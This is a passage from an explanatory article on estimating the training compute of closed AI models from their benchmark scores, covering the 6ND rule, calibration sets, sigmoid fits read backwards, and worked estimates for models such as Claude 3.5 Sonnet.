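# Estimating the training compute of closed AI models from their benchmark scores

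## Training compute and why benchmark scores carry information about it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it roughly indicates how much a model cost to build and how capable it is. Developers used to publish this figure fairly freely, or give enough detail to work it out, but many have stopped. When developers do not disclose it, outsiders can still run the model through standard tests and check how much compute other models needed to do equally well.

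### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the floating point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers stored with a fractional part. FLOP is an amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise.

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, which usually takes up most of the compute, developers split text into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones), run it through the model, and adjust the parameters slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. In post-training, they then tune the model to follow instructions and to do better at tasks such as coding.

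Two numbers are enough to estimate the compute of pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, according to the documentation of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

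Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful example because Meta published the numbers needed to apply the rule. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports the same figure.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N in the rule has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion per token, so Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6 × 21 billion × 10.2 trillion, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 236 billion would make the estimate about eleven times too large.

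Numbers like these are hard to compare by eye, and researchers nearly always use their base-10 logarithms. Each unit on this scale is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. Llama 3.1 405B is at 25.6, and GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP according to the table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), is at 23.5. The models in that table range from 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the smallest version of Google's LaMDA to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Google's PaLM, a difference of almost six orders of magnitude.

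### What closed developers withhold

That table also shows how much was once public, since it gives parameters, tokens and FLOP for models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. Epoch AI's later table of test results leaves the compute column blank for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. For GPT-4o, there is only a note that the figure is "Not known" and that the model is more capable than GPT-4.

Here, a closed model is one whose developer withholds the figures needed to calculate its training compute: parameters, training tokens, hardware and training time. This differs slightly from the usual meaning, because a model that anyone can download still counts as closed if its developer doesn't disclose how many tokens it was trained on. Others can get the parameter count N from the download but not the token count D, and the rule requires both.

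When the figures are available, one can estimate training compute directly, either by counting the operations, as above, or by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved in practice and the time they ran. Neither method works for a closed model without guesswork or leaks. But the developer cannot easily hide how the model performs, since paying customers can test it.

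### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The score is normally the percentage a model gets right. Three of them come up again and again in this subject:

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They come from a larger set, GPQA, which specialists wrote to be difficult for non-specialists even with a search engine to hand.
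- MATH is a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, graded from Level 1 to Level 5. There are no options to choose from, so guessing is of little use.

The Llama 3.1 models show how such scores change as compute grows. Meta trained three sizes on much the same data. The table below gives Meta's own scores for the post-trained versions, along with the compute calculated with the rule, using Meta's round figure of 15 trillion tokens for the two smaller models.

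| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Log10 | MMLU | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 23.9 | 69.4 | 32.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 24.8 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 25.6 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 73.8 |

All three scores rise at each step, but much less at the second than at the first. MMLU scores had little room to rise above 83.6. Meta also used the largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which helped their scores.

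Epoch AI found that, across many developers, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP. Below that, most models do little better than chance. On MATH Level 5, the gain is about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more noise.

### From compute to loss to score

A model's benchmark scores depend on its training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it. The usual explanation is that compute affects the model's prediction loss, which in turn affects its scores.

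Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and pretraining aims to reduce it. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the overall loss is the average over a long text. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it gave it a probability of one tenth.

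More compute brings the loss down in a very regular way. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give one common form of the relationship:

L = c / C^γ + h

The constants c, γ and h come from fitting the formula to a series of training runs. No amount of compute will take the loss below h, because text is never fully predictable. The part of the loss above h shrinks by the same proportion each time compute goes up tenfold, which is the reason for working on a logarithmic scale.

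The link from loss to score is less exact. Training text contains many facts, worked solutions and pieces of computer code, and a model must learn some of what benchmarks test to predict them well. A model with a high loss scores at about the level of guessing. As the loss falls, the score rises steeply, then more slowly as it nears 100%, forming an S-shaped curve.

Meta used both links to forecast a benchmark score before it trained Llama 3.1 405B. Its researchers trained small models with budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and measured how the loss on the correct answers to a science test, ARC Challenge, fell with compute. They then fitted an S-curve from that loss to the test score, using the older Llama 2 models as well to cover the upper part of the curve. The forecast extrapolated almost four orders of magnitude in compute beyond the small models and was only slightly below the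 large model's actual score.

Researchers disagree about whether loss is a useful intermediate step between compute and benchmark score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that going through loss adds together the errors of two fits, and that it is better to fit the score directly to compute. The disagreement matters little in practice for closed models, because their developers normally publish neither compute nor loss. Anyone estimating their compute has to work directly from the score, and loss only helps explain why that might work.

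### Tight within a family, loose between developers

How well compute predicts benchmark scores depends a great deal on which models are compared. Krajewski and his colleagues at Apple used one training recipe for all their models, with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. They fitted curves to the smaller runs and used them to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average across twelve benchmarks.

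The same holds, if less perfectly, for families of models that companies have actually released. A family here means a set of models of different sizes from one developer with one recipe, like the three Llamas above. Ruan and his co-authors gathered benchmark results for 77 models in 21 families and boiled them down to a few measures of general capability. Within each family whose training compute they could establish, the main measure rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. In their notation:

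S ≈ θ × log C + ν

S is capability, and θ and ν describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into capability. Both values differ between families, so estimating compute C from S requires the θ and ν of the family in question. Nobody outside the company has these values for a closed model, so the estimator has to use typical values from other developers' models. If the closed model's developer is unusually efficient, the estimate of C will be too high.

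Models released within months of each other can take very different amounts of compute to reach the same score. In Epoch AI's results, DeepSeek-V2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, released about a month apart in 2024, both scored 42% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V2 took about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Nemotron about 1.8 × 10^25, eighteen times as much. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B, released a few months earlier and trained with slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V2, scored 29%.

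A much larger sample shows the same pattern as those hand-picked cases. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Even among models from the same developer, with release period taken into account, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. That factor is large, though some of it must be noise in the scores and compute figures, because the calculation counts everything the regression doesn't explain as efficiency. Post-training probably accounts for part of it too, since instruction tuning and similar techniques can shift scores substantially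 without changing pretraining compute (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026).

We can use benchmark scores to rank models roughly by training compute, even when developers differ greatly in efficiency, because the range of compute is so wide. In the same sample, a model at the 95th percentile of compute had used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Mertens and colleagues also find that 80–90% of the performance of the very best models comes from scale, which is encouraging because the closed models people most want to know about tend to be near the top. Any single estimate is still imprecise. If a developer is five times as efficient as its peers, an estimate that assumes typical efficiency will be about five times too high.

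### The method in outline

Epoch AI's documentation describes a four-step procedure. The first step is to collect models whose training compute is known, along with their scores on several benchmarks. The second is to fit a curve for each benchmark that gives the score as a function of the logarithm of compute. The third is to find the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score. The fourth is to combine the estimates from several benchmarks and test the procedure by holding back some of the known results and checking that the estimates remain reasonable.

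### Who wants the number

Researchers want to know models' training compute so they can track how fast the inputs to AI are growing. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Such a trend depends heavily on the largest models, which often have no published compute figures. Epoch AI could include GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the two largest models in its analysis, only by estimating their compute itself.

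The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute to help identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which carry extra duties. Article 51(2) presumes that a model poses such risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the text of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that amount. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate models itself.

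Providers have to notify the EU's AI Office of models in this class. According to EUbusiness, the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act that came into force on 27 July did not suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The threshold may still change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

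A provider can look up its own training compute, but anyone else has to estimate whether a closed model is above the threshold, and the estimate's range may well include values on both sides. For example, Epoch AI used public information to estimate GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25.

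## Choosing the models with known compute and the scores to compare

The calibration set is the group of models with known training compute and benchmark scores to which an estimator fits the curve. An estimate for a closed model is in effect a comparison with these models, so it changes when the set changes. Epoch AI's database has a training compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models, and some of those are not language models.

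### How uncertain known compute is

Even a well-documented model can have two different compute figures. For Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, the notes to Epoch AI's table of GPQA Diamond results contain two calculations. The first counts operations: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The second starts from the 6.4 million GPU-hours that Meta reported, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour:

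990 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 6.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.43 = 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP

990 × 10^12 is the chip's peak speed, and 0.43 is the utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieved. Meta achieved 38–41% with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI assumed that the smaller model reached a slightly higher 43% because it needs fewer machines working together. The two calculations would agree only if utilisation had been about 28%, a little below the 30–50% that *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI's database, gives as typical. Some of the GPU-hours may also have gone to work other than the main training run.

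Epoch AI records the geometric mean of the two results, 7.9 × 10^24, but uses 6.3 × 10^24 elsewhere. The same table lists the lower figure for Hermes 2 Theta, a version of Llama 3 70B that Nous Research tuned further. Epoch AI also used it for the 70B model when testing how well benchmark scores recover known compute.

The two methods often agree better than this. For Llama 2 70B they give 8.4 × 10^23 and 7.7 × 10^23, and for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B they give 1.8 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^25. Epoch AI prefers counting when it has the numbers, because counting doesn't require guessing the utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute calls counting the more precise method. The Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, recommends leaving out operations that a developer repeats only to save memory or spends on versions of the model it later discards.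 A developer that included them would publish a higher figure for the same model.

Some entries in the GPQA Diamond table are much less certain. The Chinese company Zhipu AI said it had trained GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens but did not say how many parameters the model has, so the figure of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP relies on an outsider's guess of 200 billion parameters. The Mistral Large figure of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts from a press report that training cost less than €20 million, divides that sum by a rental price of €1.90 per chip-hour, and assumes 30% utilisation.

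Epoch AI grades its figures by how far off they could be, and each grade stands for a 90% confidence interval:

- *Confident* means within a factor of about 3 either way. It covers figures that the developer reported directly, and also estimates where only the utilisation is missing.
- *Likely* means within a factor of 10. MedBERT is an example of the kind of gap that can lead to this grade: its developers didn't report the numerical precision they used, which could change the answer fourfold.
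- *Speculative* means within a factor of about 31. These estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported details such as training time.

The grade describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so it can make the compute figure look less certain than it is. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, but its 90% interval for GPT-4's compute extends less than a factor of 3 above or below the estimate.

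### Why these errors flatten the curve

Random errors in known compute make the fitted line too flat, even when it is fitted to many models. Some of the models with the highest recorded compute are in that group only because their figures are too high. Their scores reflect the smaller amount they really used, which pulls down the right-hand end of the line. At the left-hand end, figures that are too low pull the line up.

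For a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares, the size of the effect is:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the models' true log10 compute, and E is the variance of the errors in the log10 compute figures. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the models' true compute and to their scores.

The GPQA Diamond table has 14 entries with recorded compute of at least 10^24 FLOP, and their log10 compute has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Suppose this is the true spread and the true slope is 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. If every figure in the set had the same grade, the fitted slopes would be as follows.

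| Grade of all figures | 90% range | Standard deviation of error (log10) | Fitted slope (points per tenfold increase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× either way | 0.30 | 8.8 |
| Likely | 10× either way | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Speculative | 31× either way | 0.91 | 2.8 |

Flattening matters because the line is used in reverse, to estimate compute from scores. If a closed model scores 12 points above the calibration set's average, the true slope implies that it used ten times the average compute. A slope of 8.8 implies about 23 times, which is more than double the true value. For models that score below the average, the estimates are too low.

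These figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast, since compute counts based on published parameters and tokens are usually accurate to well within a factor of 3. A wider range of compute also helps, because it makes V larger. But widening the range means adding small models, whose near-chance scores on GPQA Diamond provide almost no information about the slope.

If all the models share an error, so that every compute figure in the set is 50% too high, the slope stays the same and every estimate is also 50% too high.

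### Making the scores comparable

A model's score depends partly on how the tester runs the benchmark. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives all models practically the same prompt, which contains the question, the possible answers, and an instruction to think step by step and finish with a letter in a set format. The step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, tends to help on questions that take several steps. The prompt is "zero-shot", meaning it contains no worked examples, whereas a five-shot prompt would contain five.

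Sampling settings vary more. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Epoch AI uses the default temperature of whichever service runs the model. In the table, it is 1.0 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, 0.7 for the Llamas and 0.2 for Nemotron-4. Because the outputs are partly random, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times and averages the results.

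Settings such as the prompt and temperature seem to matter little for recent models on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI varied both with gpt-oss, a downloadable model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, because the test is short and scores varied about as much between runs with the same setup. For eight leading models, Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at between 2.0 and 3.2 points. If scores rise 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, an error of 3 points changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8.

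Formatting can matter far more. Llama 3 8B and Yi-1.5 34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, took almost the same compute to train, 7.2 and 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama scored 30%, but Yi scored 6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Epoch AI attributes scores below chance to answers in the wrong format, which get no marks even if they're correct. A score like Yi's is very weak evidence of training compute, so it is better to leave it out or mark the answers again by a more lenient rule.

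Developers' own scores are another source of differences. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3. That 10-point gap corresponds to almost a sevenfold difference in estimated compute. Epoch AI attributes it to different settings but can't say which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. More reassuringly, when Epoch AI later compared eight models, one per developer, the reported scores were all within 3 points of its own. But with standard errors of this size, the comparison could easily have missed an inflation of 4 points, and it covered only one benchmark.

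The source of the scores can change the slope as well. Between Llama 3.1 8B and the 405B model, Meta's own GPQA scores rise by about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's scores for the same two models are 25% and 51%, a gain of about 15. (Meta's results are labelled GPQA rather than GPQA Diamond, so different questions may account for some of this.)

It matters most that the closed model and the calibration set are tested with the same procedure. If a clumsy prompt lowers every model's score by 3 points, the calibration curve shifts down too and the estimate barely changes. A difference in procedure between open and closed models is much worse, and it happens easily because their scores tend to come from different sources. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5, most scores came from a public leaderboard that used four worked examples. The leaderboard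 didn't cover closed models or some of the largest open ones, so they took 11 scores from Epoch AI, which uses no examples. They considered this acceptable for a secondary check. In a calibration set, the same mismatch could lead to underestimates of closed models' compute if the examples raise scores.

Faulty hosting can have the opposite effect and make a closed model look larger. Testers often run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, through outside companies, and Epoch AI found that some of these companies returned errors or cut answers short. If unnoticed, these faults lower the scores of the calibration set but not those of a closed model hosted by its developer. Epoch AI says it fixes such errors before it publishes scores, except in pathological cases.

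### Which developers publish their compute

A calibration set is never a random sample of models, because developers decide what to disclose. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond table covers 48 model versions released up to October 2024, and only 20 have a compute figure. Anyone can download 17 of those 20. Five come from Meta and eight from Chinese developers. The other three, GPT-4, GLM-4 and Mistral Large, are closed models, and their compute figures are among the least reliable in the table, so a careful estimator would leave them out or give them less weight.

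The 20 models are also not fully independent. Hermes 2 Theta is a variant of Llama 3 70B, so any error in the compute figure for one also affects the other. This is a bigger problem in large samples. For example, Mertens and colleagues found training-data sizes for 211 base models, which account for 770 of the models on their main leaderboard.

Few models at the top of the range have known compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, but Epoch AI rates only nine of the compute figures as high-precision. One of the nine is for an early version of GLM-4, listed at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the same figure is elsewhere based on a guessed parameter count. The highest-scoring models also tend to be unavailable for download. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 beat Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 points on GPQA Diamond, although o1 also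 uses extra compute when it answers.

A closed model can therefore score higher than every model in the calibration set. In the GPQA Diamond table, the highest score for a model with a compute figure is Llama 3.1 405B's 51%. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56%, so estimating its compute requires extending the curve beyond the data. A straight line drawn from Llama's score at 12 points per tenfold increase in compute gives an estimate of about 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, based on several benchmarks and a set restricted to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The choice of models and benchmarks changes the estimate almost threefold.

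Extending the curve is risky because the slope may not stay the same. Mertens and colleagues measure performance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79 across all their models, but by only 0.47 among the larger models of major developers. If a closed model scores 62% and a model with known compute scores 50%, the first slope implies that the closed model used about 4 times as much compute, and the second implies 11 times. The flattening described above may account for some of the difference between the slopes. For 16 models in the sample, including large proprietary ones, the researchers used compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they call these estimates very uncertain.

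The choice of developers in the set also affects the estimates. According to the same regression, OpenAI gets about 2.2 times as much out of its compute as Meta does, and Microsoft gets almost 6 times as much as OpenAI. A curve fitted only to Meta's models would therefore overestimate a typical OpenAI model's compute by a factor of about 2.2, while one fitted only to Microsoft's would underestimate it by a factor of almost 6. The figure for OpenAI is so imprecise that its gap to Meta could well be zero, but a set with several developers is still safer than one dominated by a single company.

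### Keeping imputed compute out of the set

The calibration set should exclude closed models whose compute was estimated from the curve, even though large models are scarce. Including them would be circular, because their compute figures came from their scores and can't provide new evidence about how score depends on compute.

Including models whose compute was estimated from their scores would also make the method look more accurate than it is. Suppose 14 models with known compute typically lie 7 points from the curve. An estimator reads the compute of 14 closed models off that curve and adds them to the set. Because the new models lie exactly on the curve, the typical distance falls to about 5 points, although they add no information about training compute. If the original curve was too flat, the new points make the error harder to correct, especially those at the top of the range. Tests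 that hide a model's compute and try to recover it also become too easy, because the hidden figures for the added models came from much the same curve. The same circularity would undermine any later study that used these estimates to measure how compute affects scores.

Epoch AI's rule is to exclude compute figures based on benchmark performance from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute. Its database has a field for identifying these figures, "Training compute estimation method", which records how Epoch AI arrived at each one. The entry for Llama 2 70B is "Hardware, Operation counting", while the compute figures for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from benchmark scores.

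The field can list several methods, so a model should be left out if benchmark performance is any one of them. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large 2 combines benchmark scores with details of the earlier Mistral Large and of Mistral's computing cluster, and its estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines benchmark scores with hardware details. Using either estimate would be partly circular.

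## Fitting score against compute and reading the curve backwards

With a calibration set in hand, an estimator can fit the curve for a single benchmark and read it backwards.

### The S-curve

For the S-shaped relationship between compute and score, Epoch AI uses a curve called a sigmoid. A version with an adjustable floor and ceiling is:

score = g + (u − g) / (1 + exp(−k(log10 C − m)))

C is training compute in FLOP, and the curve has four parameters:

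- g is the floor, the score a model gets by guessing. It is 25% on GPQA Diamond and about 0% on MATH.
- u is the ceiling, which the score approaches as compute grows. It is 100% unless some of the official answers are wrong, in which case even a perfect model would score a little less.
- m is the midpoint, the log10 compute at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling.
- k is the steepness. At the midpoint, the score rises at a rate of k(u − g)/4 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

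One or two dozen models are rarely enough to fit all four parameters. It is sensible to set g and u in advance and fit only k and m, because the number of answer options determines g, and few models with known compute score high enough to estimate u.

Suppose, for illustration, that g = 25%, u = 100%, k = 0.7 and m = 26.5. Llama 3.1 405B has a log10 compute of 25.58, which is 0.92 below the midpoint m. The exponential is exp(0.7 × 0.92) = 1.90, so the curve gives 25 + 75/2.90 = 51%, which matches the score Epoch AI measured. At that point the curve rises by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute.

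### Reading it backwards

To get compute from a score s, first isolate the exponential:

(s − g) / (u − g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(log10 C − m)))

(u − s) / (s − g) = exp(−k(log10 C − m))

The second line comes from turning both sides of the first upside down and subtracting 1. Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives the inverse:

log10 C = m + (1/k) × ln((s − g) / (u − s))

The fraction is the score's distance above the floor divided by its distance below the ceiling. For a score of 56% on the illustrative curve, ln(31/44) is −0.35, so log10 C = 26.5 − 0.35/0.7 = 26.0 and C is 10^26 FLOP.

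The formula can't estimate compute from a score at or below the floor, or at or above the ceiling. For example, Yi-1.5 34B's score of 6% on GPQA Diamond would require taking the logarithm of a negative number.

### When a straight line will do

In the middle of the curve, a straight line gives almost the same compute estimate. The table compares the illustrative curve with a line that passes through Llama 3.1 405B's score and rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. The last column shows how much the curve's estimate grows if the model scores one point higher.

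| GPQA Diamond score | Log10 C from the S-curve | Log10 C from the line | Effect of one more point on the S-curve's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22.7 | 23.8 | × 1.9 |
| 40% | 24.5 | 24.7 | × 1.3 |
| 56% | 26.0 | 26.0 | × 1.2 |
| 70% | 27.1 | 27.2 | × 1.2 |
| 90% | 29.2 | 28.8 | × 1.5 |
| 95% | 30.3 | 29.2 | × 2.2 |

For scores between 40% and 70%, the compute estimates from the line and the curve differ by at most a factor of 1.4. At a score of 30%, the line's estimate is about 13 times the curve's, and at 95% it is a tenth of the curve's.

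The curve has the more plausible shape at the ends, but its estimates there are still poor. A one-point change in score can double the estimate, and GPQA Diamond scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points. Near the top, the estimates also depend heavily on the assumed ceiling, u. If u were 97% instead of 100%, with k and m unchanged, the estimate for a score of 95% would be about 20 times higher. Even with a ceiling of 100%, the estimate for that score is 4,000 times the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok-3, the largest figure in its mid-2025 list. It is safer to drop a benchmark once a model's score gets close to the ceiling.

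### David Owen's study

The choice of a sigmoid comes from David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023). Owen gathered results on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, for 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, with compute spanning five orders of magnitude.

Owen fitted curves that predict score from "scaled compute", the training compute that would reach a model's estimated loss with the best combination of parameters and training tokens. He used this instead of raw compute because the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and some combinations give a lower loss than others. He estimated each model's loss from its parameters and tokens using published scaling laws, then converted that loss into scaled compute. He preferred curves with few fitted parameters because he had only tens of data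 points per task.

Reading such a curve backwards gives scaled compute, which can be well below actual training compute for a small model trained on a lot of text. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 39 for the 405B model. Epoch AI's later procedure fits scores to actual training compute instead. This is somewhat less precise, but it estimates the quantity people want, and nobody outside the company knows how a closed model's compute was divided between parameters and training tokens.

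Owen back-tested the curves by hiding the models with the most compute, fitting a curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden scores. For overall benchmark scores, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average when extrapolating one order of magnitude in compute, and the errors grew with distance. Predictions were also worse when the remaining models all scored badly, because a steep rise is hard to foresee from low scores. Scores on single BIG-Bench tasks were much less predictable, which is a good reason to work with whole benchmarks. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but some had far larger ones, particularly multiple-choice tasks.

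An error of 6 points is modest for a forecast of scores but less so for an estimate of compute. On a benchmark where scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, it changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 3. One of Owen's forecasts shows the same effect. His central estimate of the scaled compute a model would need to exceed human-level performance on BIG-Bench, which he put at 80%, was 6 × 10^25 FLOP. For a probability of about 90%, the estimate rose to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times as much.

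Ruan and colleagues point out that Owen's fits pool model families that may differ in compute efficiency. In their tests on four BIG-Bench tasks, training compute predicted scores much less accurately than a measure of general capability drawn from other benchmarks. The capability measure helps with forecasting scores, but estimating a closed model's compute still requires a step that relates scores to compute.

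The sigmoid has held up well in later work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares it with a more flexible rising curve, a step function and a flat line, fitting each to models from one period and testing it on models from the next, across six benchmarks. The sigmoid had the lowest calibration error on the later models, 2.2%, against 2.4% for the flexible curve and 3.6% for the flat line. It also came close to the flexible curve on GPQA Diamond for closed frontier models with known compute. However, these curves trace the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. Reading one backwards would give the compute that the most successful models need for a score, and would underestimate the compute of an ordinary model.

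### The slopes on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5

Epoch AI's two slopes are the most useful numbers for quick estimates. With each tenfold increase in compute, scores rise by about 12 points on GPQA Diamond (above 10^24 FLOP) and about 17 points on MATH Level 5.

MATH Level 5 gives a less precise estimate of compute than GPQA Diamond, even though its scores rise faster with compute. A 5-point difference in score corresponds to a 2-fold difference in compute on MATH Level 5 and a 2.6-fold difference on GPQA Diamond, but MATH Level 5 scores vary more among models trained with similar compute. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B all have recorded compute of 7.8 or 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, yet they scored 22%, 39% and 58% on MATH Level 5. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 36-point gap between Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B would correspond to a 130-fold difference in compute.

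The GPQA Diamond slope is uncertain because it depends on which models are fitted. A line through the four Llama 3 and 3.1 models with recorded compute in Epoch AI's table has a slope of 12. A line through all 14 models in the table with at least 10^24 FLOP has a slope of 4, which rises to 7 if GPT-4, GLM-4 and Mistral Large are left out because their compute figures are unreliable. Epoch AI's text also covers more recent models than the table does, including DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, so the slope it gives need not match any of these. Errors in recorded compute and differences in efficiency between developers probably lower the slope when models from different developers are combined.

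### A worked example: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The earlier estimate of about 10^26 FLOP for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet starts from two GPQA Diamond scores, 56% for Claude and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train:

1. The difference in score is 56 − 51 = 5 points.
2. At 12 points per tenfold increase, that is 5/12 = 0.42 orders of magnitude.
3. 10^0.42 is 2.6, so Claude's compute comes out at 2.6 × 3.8 × 10^25, or about 10^26 FLOP.

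The 5-point difference is also uncertain. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points. Moving the difference by one standard error in either direction gives compute estimates from 4.4 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The choice of reference model affects the estimate even more. The same slope gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP starting from DeepSeek-V2 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP starting from Nemotron-4 340B, which also scored 42% but used eighteen times the compute. A fitted curve averages over the whole set of models instead of relying on one.

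MATH Level 5 gives a lower figure than GPQA Diamond. Claude scored 46% on MATH Level 5 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 45%, so a slope of 17 points per tenfold increase in compute implies that Claude used only 1.15 times Llama's compute, or 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But DeepSeek-V2.5, a later model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, also scored 46%, so using it as the reference would give that same figure for Claude.

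Epoch AI's own estimate, the median over many benchmarks, is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is probably nearer the truth than the GPQA Diamond estimate of 10^26. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI converts a similar remark about its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. If the same range applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the GPQA Diamond estimate is at the top of it.

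### Two ways to run the regression

So far the estimator has predicted score from compute and then turned the result around. Statisticians call this classical calibration. The alternative, inverse calibration, predicts log10 compute directly from the score, and so needs no inversion. (The names vary, and Parker, Vining and colleagues, in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, call the two methods "inverse" and "reverse" regression.)

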